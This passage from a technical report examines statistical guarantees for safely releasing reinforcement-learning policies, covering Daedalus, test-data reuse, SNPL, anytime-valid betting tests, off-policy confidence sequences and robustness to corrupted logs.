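2. Put a fifth of the batch in the training set and the rest in the test set.
3. Search the training set for one candidate.
4. Use the test set and importance weights to compute a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected return. The candidate passes if this bound is at or above the floor.
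5. If the candidate passes and the training data also predict that it will beat every listed policy, add it to the list and empty the test set.

After a failure, Daedalus keeps the test set and adds to it from the next batch. With batches of 50, each iteration adds 10 training and 40 test trajectories, so after three failures in a row, the next candidate is tested on 160 trajectories.

For each policy, the search in step 3 predicts the lower bound that the test set would give, then picks the policy with the highest predicted return among those that should pass. With few trajectories, this tends to find policies that look excellent on the training set and then fail the test. The paper's remedy is to mix the new policy with the initial one. At a mixing weight of one half, an action with an initial probability of 0.4 must stay between 0.2 and 0.7. Cross-validation, which trains on part of the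 training set and checks on the rest, chooses the weight. The experiments used cross-validation only until the first policy change, because after that it added computing time without much benefit.

The floor stays at the initial policy's performance even as the policies improve. A new policy must exceed that floor with high confidence, but it only has to be predicted to beat the current policy. Daedalus can therefore replace a good policy with a worse one that is still above the floor. Old policies stay on the list, so step 1 can switch back if later data suggest the new policy is performing poorly, but there is no guarantee of how soon this will happen.

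### One iteration and a whole run

Thomas and colleagues claim that each iteration adds an unsafe policy with probability at most $\delta$. For $k$ iterations together, the published paper prints a bound of $\min\{1, 2\delta\}$, which would mean that a long run is hardly riskier than a single test. This is a misprint. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the bound to

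$$\min\{1,\,k\delta\},$$

which simply adds up the error probabilities of the $k$ iterations.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the corrected bound reaches 1 after 20 iterations. The paper's longest gridworld runs have 14 iterations and its longest Mountain Car runs have 18, so the whole-run bounds are 70% and 90%, respectively. The paper's 95% confidence applies to a single iteration.

Thomas leaves open whether the tighter bound $1-(1-\delta)^k$ also holds, since the tests share a training set and are not independent. For 18 iterations, it would give 60%. Sharing a training set does not by itself invalidate the bound. If Daedalus emptied the test set after every test, it would test each candidate on fresh data, and the chance of a false certification would be at most $\delta$ given all earlier events. Each iteration would then avoid error with probability at least $1-\delta$, and multiplying these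 probabilities gives the tighter bound.

The proof has a gap because Daedalus keeps test data after a failure. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the first candidate is safe and passes half the time, and the second is always unsafe. In the 500 runs where the first candidate passed, the second faces a fresh test set and passes in up to 25. In the other 500, it faces the old test data plus a new batch. The statistical bound guarantees only that such a candidate passes on at most 50 of 1,000 accumulated test sets, and all 50 could be among those on which the first candidate failed. The total could then reach 75 false certifications in 1,000 runs, which is more than 5% in one iteration. This would require data that are unlucky for one candidate to be lucky for the next. Successive candidates usually resemble each other, so the practical danger is small.

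### Why Daedalus2 keeps its test data

Emptying the test set after each success leaves little data for the next test. With batches of 50, the next candidate has to pass using only 40 trajectories, however many the system has already collected. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose Daedalus2, a variant that never empties the test set. It also uses both the training and test data to decide which listed policy to run and whether a passing candidate looks better than the others.

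If the first candidate passes on the first test set, it collects the second batch, part of which goes into the training set and influences the second candidate. The first test set therefore helps determine the second candidate, but Daedalus2 still includes it when testing that candidate on the test data from both batches. The paper acknowledges this drawback and compares it to a scientist using the same data to form a hypothesis and to test it.

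The bias probably makes release more likely. If the first candidate passed by luck, the first test set contains unusually good outcomes for the actions it tends to choose. Once released, the candidate collects more data on those actions, and the search is likely to produce a similar candidate. The old test set then makes the new candidate look better than it is.

Thomas and colleagues accept the bias because they expect it to be small and the benefit to be large. They write that Daedalus2's test set grows with each iteration, "as opposed to always being of size β", where β is the batch size. In their pseudocode, however, Daedalus's test set also grows after failures, so Daedalus2 has an advantage only after a success. Until the first policy change, both variants collect all their data with the initial policy, and the old test data cannot influence the candidates. Daedalus2 therefore keeps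 its per-iteration guarantee during this period if it uses a distribution-free bound.

They also argue that the distribution-free bound is so conservative that its slack should far outweigh the bias. That seems plausible, but it does not apply to the bootstrap bound, which had almost no slack in their trials on skewed data. The bootstrap version also learned fastest, so an operator would be most tempted to use it.

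### What the experiments measured

All the loop experiments in the paper used Daedalus2, with $\delta = 0.05$ for each test. The gridworld is a 4 × 4 board on which an agent must reach the opposite corner in few steps. Mountain Car is a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In the digital marketing task, the agent chooses which advertisements to show to website visitors, in a simulation built from a Fortune 20 company's data.

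| Task | Runs averaged | Trajectories per batch | Longest run plotted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 100 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 50 | 900 | below 0.6% |
| Digital marketing | 10 | 50, later 100 and 500 | 3,000 | 0 |

The choice of bound strongly affected the speed of learning. The bootstrap could support an improvement after as few as 50 trajectories, the distribution-free bound needed the most data, and the t-test fell in between. In a separate Mountain Car experiment with the batch algorithm, the distribution-free bound never led to a policy change with 50 trajectories. It could support an improvement with 900, or with 400 when cross-validation kept the candidate near the initial policy. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

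Running the test in a loop also raised returns. With 200 Mountain Car trajectories and either approximate bound, the batch algorithm reached an average return of about 0.6, while Daedalus2 reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Each released policy collects data from better parts of the policy space, which tightens the bounds on even better policies. Conservative policy iteration, an older method with a theoretical improvement guarantee, would have needed more trajectories than the whole gridworld plot covers to change the policy once.

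The paper defines its error rates as the probability that a policy was incorrectly declared safe, but doesn't give the denominator. One bad run in 100 would be a rate of 1%, so a nonzero rate below 0.6% is presumably per test. In Mountain Car, 100 runs of 18 iterations make 1,800 tests, so ten false certifications would still be under 0.6%. If those ten fell in different runs, one run in ten would have released an unsafe policy. For digital marketing, zero errors in ten runs is compatible with a per-run error rate of up to about 26%.

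The experiments are also a weak test of the bias from old test data. A test can falsely certify a candidate only if the candidate is unsafe, and the initial policies left a lot of room for improvement. The gridworld policy, for instance, started at a return of about 0.22 on a scale that ends at 1. Once the search had some data, most of its candidates were probably well above the floor. A harder trial would start from a near-optimal policy, so that many candidates fall just below the floor, and count how many of them Daedalus2 releases.

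### Three problems that look alike

Daedalus and Daedalus2 have three separate statistical problems. The operator looks repeatedly at the same candidate, tests many candidates, and may test a candidate on data that influenced its selection. A confidence sequence solves only the problem of repeated looks.

Suppose the search proposes the same policy in every iteration. The operator then tests it on 40 trajectories, on 80, on 120 and so on, and a single confidence sequence keeps the total error at or below $\delta$.

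Now suppose the search proposes 20 different unsafe candidates, and each gets its own 95% confidence sequence on fresh, independent data. Each sequence is valid, but its guarantee covers only one candidate, so the probability that at least one candidate passes can be as high as $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%. To protect the whole run, the operator has to divide the allowed error among the candidates.

Reusing test data can do more damage than either. In the earlier clinic example, 36 of 1,000 patients came to harm under a randomised choice between two doses. If the records contain enough detail to tell patients apart, a search with access to them can build a policy that switches exactly those 36 people to the dose they didn't receive. Every harmful record then has an importance weight of zero, so the estimated harm rate is also zero. A wider margin helps little, because the estimate carries no information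 about new patients. A betting test also fails, because the search chose the policy after seeing the records.

The leak in Daedalus2 is much narrower, because old test data influence later candidates only through passes, failures and a few comparisons between listed policies. Whether this leak is acceptable depends on how many different candidates it could lead to.

### Reusing test data at a known price

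The cleanest solution is to collect new test data for each candidate, but that may be impractical when a medical specialist must label each case. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues warned in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that a developer who repeatedly consults one test set can easily overfit to it. They showed two ways to keep the results valid. One limits how much information the developer gets from the test results, measured by description length. The other uses differential privacy, a data-protection technique that adds noise so that no single record has much influence on the output.

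If the developer can arrive at no more than $N$ different candidates across all possible test results, testing each at error level $\delta/N$ keeps the total error probability at or below $\delta$. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) keep $N$ as small as they can by releasing only a one-bit description of each test result, "approved" or "not approved". They were motivated by the US Food and Drug Administration's interest in letting manufacturers update medical software after approval.

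When each test returns one bit, the possible candidates form a tree. There is one first candidate, two possible second candidates (one for each result of the first test), four possible third candidates, and so on. A plan for $T$ tests contains $2^T-1$ possible candidates. The developer tests only $T$ of them, but the data determine which ones, so the correction must cover the whole tree.

For ten tests, the tree has 1,023 candidates. In the running example, with a 5% harm limit and 2,000 cases, Hoeffding's margin grows from 2.7 to 5.0 percentage points, so only a candidate with no harms can pass. Splitting the same 2,000 cases into ten fresh test sets of 200 is worse, because the margin is 11.5 points if each test gets a tenth of the allowed error.

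Feng and colleagues think that dividing the error equally over the tree is too cautious, because successive versions of a model tend to pass or fail together. Their procedures account for this correlation and transfer an approved version's share of the error to later versions. In their experiments, these procedures controlled the error rate and approved substantially more of the beneficial updates than earlier methods did.

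The same count suggests how Daedalus2 could have kept its old test data and still had a proof. Suppose the two comparisons used training data alone, as in the original Daedalus, so that only pass-or-fail results influenced later steps. Eighteen tests would then allow 262,143 possible candidates. Correcting for all of them would make a Hoeffding margin about 2.3 times as wide as for a single 5% test, but pooling 18 batches instead of using only the latest would shrink it by a factor of about 4.2. So in a long run, a fully corrected test on all the data would have a smaller margin than an uncorrected test on the newest batch.

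### SNPL

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025), short for "safe noisy policy learning", applies differential privacy directly to the choice of policy. The method uses the whole dataset both to choose a policy and to certify it. The user specifies a goal, such as keeping more customers, and guardrails, such as a limit on costs.

The method requires the selection to be $\epsilon$-stable. If one person's record changes, the probability of any given selection may grow by a factor of at most $e^{\epsilon}$. SNPL achieves this in four steps:

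1. Compute confidence bounds for each policy in a fixed list of candidates.
2. Add random noise to the bounds and to the passing threshold, and shortlist the policies that pass this noisy comparison, up to a maximum number.
3. Recompute the bounds for the shortlist without noise, at a stricter error level.
4. Return the shortlisted policy with the best estimated goal outcome among those that meet every guardrail, or keep the baseline policy if none does.

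The stricter level comes from a comparison with an imaginary dataset of the same size, drawn independently after the selection. On such fresh data, ordinary bounds would be valid. Stability limits how much more often they can fail on the data that the selection really used. With $\epsilon=\gamma/\sqrt n$ for a sample of size $n$, and any small allowance $\nu$ between 0 and $\delta$, the bounds must use the level

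$$\delta'=(\delta-\nu)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}-\gamma\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\nu)}{2}}\Big).$$

Cho and colleagues set $\delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. The best choice of $\nu$ then gives $\delta' \approx 0.081$, a small reduction from $\delta$. The noise is a bigger drawback than this reduction because it can keep good policies off the shortlist. At $\gamma = 0.5$ there is less noise, but $\delta'$ falls to about 0.035.

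SNPL was tested on data from a randomised text-message experiment at a large technology company. The test data covered about 13,000 users, and there were 2,949 candidate policies. A policy had to improve retention without raising costs by more than 50%. In 300 simulations that resampled 12,000 users, SNPL with exact bounds found a certifiable policy 99.3% of the time. Data splitting and a correction over all 2,949 policies each found one at most 34% of the time. SNPL never returned a policy that violated a guardrail.

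The advantage depends on weak effects and a long list of candidates. In a synthetic test with stronger effects and 500 candidates, SNPL succeeded in 18.6% of runs, compared with 62.6% for the correction over all candidates. Data splitting works poorly when effects are weak because a policy that looks safe on one part of the data often fails on the other. The two parts agree when effects are strong, so SNPL's noise hurts its performance unnecessarily.

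Fresh data also do not correct for a poor approximation. When one data-splitting variant used bounds that assume normality and had at most 500 cases, 44% of the policies it returned violated a guardrail.

SNPL's proof covers one selection from a fixed batch of independent records, but Daedalus makes many selections from a growing dataset, and its earlier releases influence which data it collects. In differential privacy, the $\epsilon$ values of successive selections add up in the worst case, so an online version of SNPL would need to limit their total over the run. It would also need a new argument to handle data influenced by earlier selections.

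### A repaired loop

The following loop uses fresh data and a betting test to handle all three problems. It is an illustration, not a published algorithm, and this report includes no experiments on it.

```
 1  current ← initial policy;  train ← empty;  j ← 0
 2  repeat:
 3      run current for one batch; add the trajectories to train
 4      search train for a candidate; if none looks good, go to 3
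 5      j ← j + 1;  freeze the candidate;  δ_j ← δ / (j(j+1));  W ← 1
 6      repeat:
 7          choose a bet λ between 0 and 1/floor
 8          run current for one new trajectory;
            X ← its return × the candidate's importance weight
 9          W ← W × (1 + λ(X − floor))
10      until W ≥ 1/δ_j or the operator gives up
11      add the test trajectories to train
12      if W ≥ 1/δ_j: current ← candidate
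```

Lines 3 and 4 support no guarantee. A poor search wastes time but cannot make the test invalid.

Lines 5 and 8 prevent the reuse of test data. The loop freezes the candidate before any of its test trajectories exist, so the test data cannot have influenced the choice of candidate. If the candidate is unsafe, the expected value of $X$ is below the floor, and the expected multiplier in line 9 is at most 1. The multiplier is never negative, because returns and weights are at least zero. The test therefore needs no upper limit on the importance weights, although very uneven weights force small bets and slow the test.

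Lines 9 and 10 allow unlimited looks at the data and an early exit, because Ville's inequality limits the probability that an unsafe candidate ever passes to at most $\delta_j$. If the search proposes the same policy again, it counts as a new candidate and starts with a wealth of 1.

The shares $\delta_j$ in line 5 add up to $\delta$, so the probability that the loop ever releases an unsafe policy is at most $\delta$, however many candidates it tests and however long it runs. If $\delta=0.05$, the first candidate needs a wealth of 40 to pass, and the tenth needs 2,200. Wealth grows multiplicatively, so the tenth test takes about 2.6 times as long as a test at the full 5% level.

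Line 11 of the repaired loop partly makes up for the need for fresh test data by moving the test trajectories to the training set after every test, so the search can eventually learn from all of them. Daedalus discards its test trajectories after a success, although it could safely reuse them for training because the next candidate is tested on new data anyway.

The loop still starts each new candidate with no accumulated evidence, so it loses what made Daedalus2 attractive. It also keeps the collecting policy fixed throughout a test, which could last for thousands of trajectories. If the learner updated its policy after every case, the importance weights in line 8 would have to change with each trajectory.

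## Testing a new policy on data from a policy that is still learning

The repaired loop can update the collecting policy during a test. A betting test stays valid even if that policy changes after every case, as long as the system sets the probability of each action before acting and logs it correctly.

Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, prove this for a setting in which the system repeatedly sees a situation, chooses an action and observes a reward between 0 and 1. Each action affects only its own reward, not the situations that follow. The policy $h_t$ that acts in round $t$ may depend on everything that happened in earlier rounds. The candidate $\pi$ stays the same throughout its test.

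Suppose a clinic chooses between treatments A and B. Patients recover 50% of the time with A and 70% of the time with B, but the clinic does not know this. Its learning policy adjusts the probability of giving B as results come in. The candidate policy would give B to everyone, so its value (its expected reward) is 0.7. The clinic will release it if the data show that its value is above 0.5.

### The bias in ordinary averages

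The recovery rate among patients who received B is usually a biased estimate of the candidate's value when earlier results influence who receives B.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) work through a small example in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. A greedy learner tries each of two actions once and gives the third trial to whichever did better, with ties going to action 1. Suppose both actions succeed half the time. With probability 1/2, action 1 succeeds at first and gets a second trial, so its expected average is 0.75. With probability 1/4, both actions fail at first and action 1 still gets a second trial, so its expected average is 0.25. With probability 1/4, only action 1 fails, so action 2 gets the third trial and action 1's average stays at 0. Overall, action 1's expected average is 0.4375 instead of 0.5. For general success rates $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the bias in action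 1's average is $-\tfrac12\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\mu_2$.

The learning policy tends to stop trying an action whose early rewards are low by chance, so that action's average stays too low, whereas an action with high early rewards gets more trials, which bring its average back towards the true mean.

The underestimation of rewards that Nie and colleagues found would be harmless in a safety test, but their result applies only to an action and a sample size fixed in advance. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, call the result's message misleading for practitioners, because averages are pushed up by two other practices, stopping when the results look good and reporting whichever action looks best at the end. For example, if an analyst stops at an action's first success and the true success rate is 50%, the expected average is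 0.69. They prove that the net bias can be upward for lil'UCB, a well-known bandit algorithm. An operator who releases the most promising candidate as soon as its record looks good is doing both.

### Why the weighted reward is unbiased

The importance weight for round $t$ is $w_t=\pi(A_t\mid X_t)/h_t(A_t\mid X_t)$, where $X_t$ is the situation and $A_t$ is the action. For a given situation, let $r(a)$ be the average reward of action $a$. Then, given everything that happened before the round,

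$$\mathbb{E}[w_tR_t\mid\text{past}]=\sum_a h_t(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{h_t(a)}\,r(a)=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a).$$

The collecting policy cancels out, so the right-hand side is the candidate's expected reward in that situation. Averaging over situations gives the candidate's value $\nu$. If the clinic gives B with probability 0.5, a recovery on B counts as 2 and everything else as 0, so the expected score is $0.5\times0.7\times2=0.7$. If the clinic comes to doubt B and lowers that probability to 0.2, a recovery on B counts as 5, and the expected score is still $0.2\times0.7\times5=0.7$.

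Weighting cannot correct data from the greedy learner above, because after an unlucky start it picks action 1 with probability zero, leaving no later observations of that action to weight. Upper-confidence-bound algorithms, which always take the action with the highest optimistic estimate, have the same problem. Weighting works in principle for Thompson sampling, which picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, but Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that those probabilities can be hard to compute.

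Weighting also corrects only for adaptive data collection, so the operator must still freeze the candidate policy before its test data arrive and use a test that allows early stopping.

### Building the lower confidence sequence

Let $\phi_t=w_tR_t$ be the weighted reward. As in the earlier betting tests, the analyst plays one game for each possible value $m$ of the candidate, and each round multiplies the wealth by

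$$1+\lambda_t\,(\phi_t-m).$$

The bet $\lambda_t$ must depend only on data from before step $t$ and lie between 0 and $1/m$. In the game where $m$ is the true value, the expected multiplier is 1, because the weighted reward is unbiased given the past. The lower bound $L_t$ is the smallest $m$ whose game still has wealth below $1/\delta$. By Ville's inequality, the probability that $L_t$ ever exceeds the true value is at most $\delta$.

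The table follows the clinic's first four patients in the game against $m=0.5$, with a constant bet of 0.25.

| Patient | Chance of B | Treatment | Recovered | Weight | Weighted reward | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | B | yes | 2 | 2 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.6 | A | yes | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | B | no | 2 | 0 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.4 | B | yes | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.58 |

As in the repaired loop, the test doesn't require knowing the maximum weight, because the lowest possible score is 0 and a huge weight can only increase the wealth. To bound a harm rate from above, the analyst applies the same construction to harmless outcomes and subtracts the resulting lower bound from 1. If the analyst weighted the harms directly, a large weight would cause a large loss, and the analyst would need to know the largest possible weight to keep the wealth from going negative.

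This matters when a few cases have extreme weights. Waudby-Smith and colleagues describe a trial that gives a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5 but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights are around 5, but a method whose interval widths scale with the maximum weight must allow for 1,000 for every patient, which makes its intervals much wider.

Large weights still make the test slow. With the best constant bet, the clinic's test would need about 36 patients on average to reach a wealth of 20 if every patient received B, about 120 if half did, about 370 if a fifth did, and about 1,640 if one in twenty did.

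The best constant bet depends on the unknown value, so Waudby-Smith and colleagues suggest

$$\lambda_t=\min\left\{\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\hat\sigma_{t-1}^2\,t\ln(1+t)}},\ \frac{c}{m}\right\},$$

where $\hat\sigma^2_{t-1}$ is the estimated variance of the earlier scores and $c$ is a constant between about 1/4 and 3/4.

### Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions

In the table, patient 2 recovered on A and still lowered the wealth. The weighted reward counts each patient who received A as a zero, which adds noise. A doubly robust term replaces some of that noise with a prediction. Let $\hat r_t(X_t,a)$ be any prediction of the reward, made from earlier data, and let $k$ be a constant chosen by the analyst. The new score is

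$$\phi_t=w_t(A_t)\big[R_t-q_t(A_t)\big]+\sum_a\pi(a\mid X_t)\,q_t(a),\qquad q_t(a)=\min\Big\{\hat r_t(X_t,a),\frac{k}{w_t(a)}\Big\}.$$

The two terms containing $q_t$ cancel on average, because weighting turns an average under $h_t$ into an average under $\pi$. The score therefore has mean $\nu$ even if the predictions are very inaccurate, but good predictions reduce its variance.

Suppose the clinic gives B half the time, predicts a 70% recovery rate for B and sets $k=1$. The cap lowers the prediction to 0.5. A recovery on B now scores 1.5, a failure on B scores −0.5, and any patient on A scores 0.5. The mean is still 0.7, but the variance falls from 0.91 to 0.46. In the game against 0.5, patients on A now leave the wealth unchanged, and the test needs about 73 patients instead of about 120.

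The cap keeps the score from falling below $-k$, so bets up to $1/(m+k)$ are safe. Without it, a failure with a large weight could push the score far below zero, and the analyst would again need to know the maximum weight. A larger $k$ lets the predictions remove more variance but requires smaller bets, which loosens the bound in small samples.

An analyst who does not trust the predictor can split the starting wealth between a game that uses it and a game that does not. Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021) tested this in an experiment on handwritten digits in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*. Using the predictor greatly improved the lower bound but made the upper bound somewhat worse. Splitting the wealth gave a bound on each side that was nearly as good as the better of the two.

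### When to switch policies

Before releasing a candidate policy, an operator can require it to beat a fixed floor, such as 0.5, or the policy already in use. Karampatziakis and colleagues call their version of the second test gated deployment. The candidate stays in staging while the current policy collects data, and each case gives a score of $w_tR_t-R_t$. The first term estimates the candidate's value and the second estimates the current policy's, so the mean score is the candidate's advantage. The operator switches to the candidate when the lower bound on this advantage exceeds zero and discards the candidate if the upper bound falls below zero.

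If the clinic's current policy gives B to half the patients, its value is 0.6 and the candidate's advantage is 0.1. The score $w_tR_t-R_t$ is never below −1, so the wealth in a test of "no advantage" can be multiplied by $1+\lambda(w_tR_t-R_t)$ at each step, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With the best constant bet and without predictions, this test takes about 360 patients, three times as many as the test against the 0.5 floor, mainly because the gap is half as large.

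Karampatziakis and colleagues tried the rule on images of handwritten digits. The action is to name the digit, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer. The current policy was a linear classifier, and the candidate was a more flexible one. To keep every weight at or below 100, the system followed the current policy 90% of the time and guessed uniformly otherwise, so each of the ten digits had at least a 1% chance. The candidate's true advantage was about 17 percentage points. At a 1% error level, the lower bound on this advantage rose above zero after 657 images, averaged over five runs. An ordinary A/B test, which runs both policies side by side, needed 440 images, 220 for each policy.

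The off-policy test therefore took about 50% more data, but it never required acting on the candidate's choices. In the A/B test, the candidate would have handled 220 cases even if it had been the worse policy. The extra data is worth collecting when a bad decision hurts someone. However, this comparison was easy because the gap was large, the collecting policy was fixed and the images came from a stable source. The random guesses also lower the current policy's accuracy, so they probably account for part of the 17 points. A new policy released without any randomness would produce no usable data for testing its successor.

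When the collecting policy is still learning, the "current policy" changes over time. Suppose the clinic gave B to 50% of its first 1,000 patients and to 90% of the next 500. A fixed candidate policy that gives B to 70% of patients has a value of 0.64, slightly better than the clinic's average of about 0.627 over all 1,500 patients. But the clinic's policy now has a value of 0.68, so switching to the candidate would lower the value by 0.04.

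A safer comparison freezes a copy of today's policy and tests the candidate against that copy on new data, while the learner continues. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give a suitable score for any two policies:

$$\theta_t=w_t^{(1)}R_t-\big[1-w_t^{(2)}(1-R_t)\big].$$

Here $w^{(1)}_t$ is the candidate's weight and $w^{(2)}_t$ is the frozen copy's. The bracket estimates the copy's value by subtracting its weighted failures from 1. The mean of the whole score equals the difference in value, and the score never falls below −1, so betting works without a maximum weight.

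An operator can also test several candidate policies on one stream of data if the list is fixed beforehand. In *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, Molitor (2026) gives each of $m$ policies a confidence sequence at error level $\delta/m$ and eliminates a policy when its upper bound falls below another policy's lower bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure never eliminates the best policy. Dividing a 5% error level among eight one-sided tests raises the required wealth from 20 to 160, which makes each test about 1.7 times as long.

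Molitor compared early stopping with a sample size planned to identify the best policy 90% of the time. Early stopping needed about 20% less data on average when the best policy's lead was 25% larger than planned for, and 60% to 80% less when the lead was two to three times as large as planned for.

He also reanalysed an experiment with 15,292 social media users in Kenya and Nigeria that tested seven ways to reduce the sharing of misinformation, plus a control group. Two policies, a training video and a set of tips from AfricaCheck, were ruled out after about 1,000 users. The control policy was ruled out after about 13,000, and three policies remained at the end. Until the control was ruled out, these bounds could not have shown that any intervention was better than doing nothing. Tracking the difference from the control directly would probably have been faster than waiting for two separate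 intervals to stop overlapping.

### Decisions over many steps

When a policy makes a sequence of decisions about the same person, each decision affects the situations that follow, so the contextual bandit model no longer fits. The analyst can still treat the whole sequence as one large action and multiply the weights of its steps. The weighted return remains unbiased and nonnegative, so the betting test remains valid, but it needs a lot of data.

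Suppose the clinic makes ten decisions per patient and gives B with probability 0.5 each time, while the candidate always chooses B. On average, only one record in 1,024 matches all ten of the candidate's choices, and the rest get a weight of zero. With 1,000 patients, there is a 38% chance that no record matches. If patients treated with B throughout recover 70% of the time, showing that the candidate's value exceeds 0.5 takes about 86,000 patients, compared with 120 when there was a single decision.

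Small policy changes inflate the variance much less. If the candidate gives B with probability 0.55 instead of 0.5, each step has a weight of 1.1 or 0.9. The average squared weight, which roughly measures the variance inflation, is about 1.1 after ten steps and 2.7 after a hundred. For the candidate that always chooses B, it is 1,024 after ten steps. A learner with long sequences may therefore have to improve through modest releases, each collecting data for the next.

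Another approach assumes that the present state contains everything relevant about the past. The analyst can then weight each state and action by how much more often the candidate would reach it than the policy that collected the data, instead of multiplying weights along the entire path. These ratios must be estimated, so an exact guarantee is hard to keep. Waudby-Smith and colleagues leave extending their methods to multi-step decisions as an open problem.

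In a 2026 *ERCIM News* article, Bongers reports asymptotic confidence sequences for the general multi-step setting. He compared one with an ordinary asymptotic interval on a gridworld game. Over many repetitions, the probability that the confidence sequence had ever missed the true value stayed below the chosen error level, while the ordinary interval did not have this protection. The article gives no error rates or sample sizes. It cites the underlying paper, with Frans Oliehoek and Matthijs Spaan, as work in progress, and no full version appears to be public yet.

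The missing figures matter because a simple plug-in interval can have zero width, as it can with rare harms, and here the problem can last much longer. In the clinic example, the first 1,000 records may include no match, so every weighted score would be zero. If the scores measured weighted harms, a candidate would pass as harmless even though no patient in those records had been treated its way. Better estimators use predictions to avoid this, but their early bounds depend on how good the predictions are.

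### Actions the old policy never takes

As in the batch test, actions missing from the data make a weighted estimate too low, which is cautious when estimating rewards but dangerous when estimating harms. Weighting the harmless outcomes instead of the harms, as above, removes the danger. The cap in the doubly robust term also helps, because an action with no chance of appearing has an infinite weight, and the cap then sets its prediction to zero. Without the cap, the analyst's guess about that action would enter the estimate with no data to correct it.

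The theorem allows the learner's probability of choosing an action to shrink over time, as long as it stays positive, but the test may then have too little data to reach a conclusion. If the learner gives B to patient $t$ with probability $1/t$, only about ten of the first 10,000 patients will receive B. The operator therefore has to keep some exploration going for the test, even after the learner has mostly stopped choosing an action, and must ensure that this exploration is safe.

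### Wrongly recorded probabilities

An error in the logged probabilities is more dangerous, because more data does not correct it. Suppose the log gives B a probability of 0.5, but a scheduling rule elsewhere in the system raises it to 0.6, and B's true recovery rate is 45%, below the floor of 50%. The weighted reward then has a mean of $0.6\times2\times0.45=0.54$, which is above the floor. With a well-chosen bet, the test certifies the candidate after about 2,900 patients on average and will almost surely do so if it runs long enough, so the 5% error level no longer holds.

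In observational studies, "doubly robust" often means that an estimate remains reliable despite errors in either the probabilities or the predictions. Waudby-Smith and colleagues use the term only for a reduction in variance when the probabilities are known, so it can mislead readers into expecting protection against wrong probabilities. In this example, a perfect prediction of 45% would cancel the error, but a clinic with such a prediction would have little need for the test.

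Correct weights average 1, and in this example they would average 1.2. The operator can check for this by running a separate confidence sequence on the weights, which takes little extra work, and stop the safety test if that sequence excludes 1. The check can miss errors that offset one another, for instance if the recorded probabilities are too low for one group of patients and too high for another.

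### Delayed outcomes and lasting effects

The construction also assumes that each reward arrives before the analyst updates the wealth. If recoveries appear within a week and failures only after three months, a test that counts results as they come in will count mostly recoveries at first. To avoid this, the operator can set a follow-up period for every patient, count the patients in order of enrolment and treat any outcome still missing at the end of the period as a failure. Each bet must then depend only on patients earlier in that order. The learner can continue to act on early results, because the weights are based on the probabilities it actually used. However, the test always lags behind enrolment by the length of the follow-up period.

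A different problem arises when actions affect later cases, for example when treating one patient protects others from infection or a recommendation changes what users want next. The bounds then apply to how the candidate would have done at each moment, given the past that the old policy produced. They do not cover how it would do after release, when its own earlier actions would shape the cases it faces.

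The betting bound also assumes that the candidate's value is constant. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the bound failed to cover the average value after an abrupt change at round 1,000. Their alternative bound tracks the candidate's average value so far, however that value changes, but this average can be high even when the current value is low.

### Corrupted logs

All of these tests assume that the logged data have not been corrupted. *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Ozisik and Thomas, 2020) examines what an attacker could achieve by altering the training data in the worst possible way. Ozisik and Thomas found that two existing Seldonian methods were extremely sensitive to even a few corrupted records. They also proposed a more robust algorithm and demonstrated it on a gridworld and a simulation of diabetes treatment.

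The clinic example shows how this weakness can arise in a betting test. With an even split between A and B, the best constant bet against 0.5 is about 0.27. Suppose an attacker adds one false record of a patient who received B with a logged probability of 0.01 and recovered. The record has a weight of 100 and multiplies the wealth by 27, which is enough to pass a test at the 5% level. The test doesn't require a maximum weight, which is useful with honest data but means that nothing limits the effect of a false record.

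The operator can cap the weights at a level chosen in advance. Capping can only lower the scores, so the lower bound stays valid. If the clinic always splits evenly, every true weight is 0 or 2, and a cap of 2 leaves them unchanged. A false recovery then multiplies the wealth by at most 1.4, so an attacker starting from the initial wealth needs at least nine of them to pass the test.

A higher threshold also helps if the operator can limit the number of altered records. With the constant bet and the cap, replacing the worst true record with the best false one multiplies the wealth by about 1.62. Five such replacements multiply it by 11, so requiring a wealth of 220 instead of 20 keeps the error at 5%, but the test takes about 1.8 times as long. This calculation is an illustration, not Ozisik and Thomas's algorithm. A higher threshold does not protect against a fault that affects every record,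 such as the scheduling rule above.

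## Constraints that must hold while the learner explores

Every test so far requires records of the actions that the candidate would take. If the old policy never takes one of those actions, someone has to try it, and the trials may break the constraint. A release test does not prevent this, because its error level covers only what the operator releases, not data collection. The gated deployment experiment relied on random guesses at handwritten digits, and guessing in this way would be dangerous if the actions were drug doses.

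The simplest precaution is to limit how often the learner explores. Zhu and Kveton (2021), in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning*, describe a common way to do this on online platforms. If exploration must keep 95% of the current policy's reward, 95% of the traffic follows the current policy and the rest goes to random actions. As long as rewards cannot be negative, this is safe no matter how bad the untried actions are. But the learner never explores more than 5% of the time, even after it finds a better action.

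### Conservative bandits

*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner that can explore more if it has performed well so far. The example is a company that wants to try new strategies while keeping its revenue above a fixed baseline at all times. Earlier work imposed the revenue requirement only at one fixed future time, which lets a learner lose heavily at first and catch up later.

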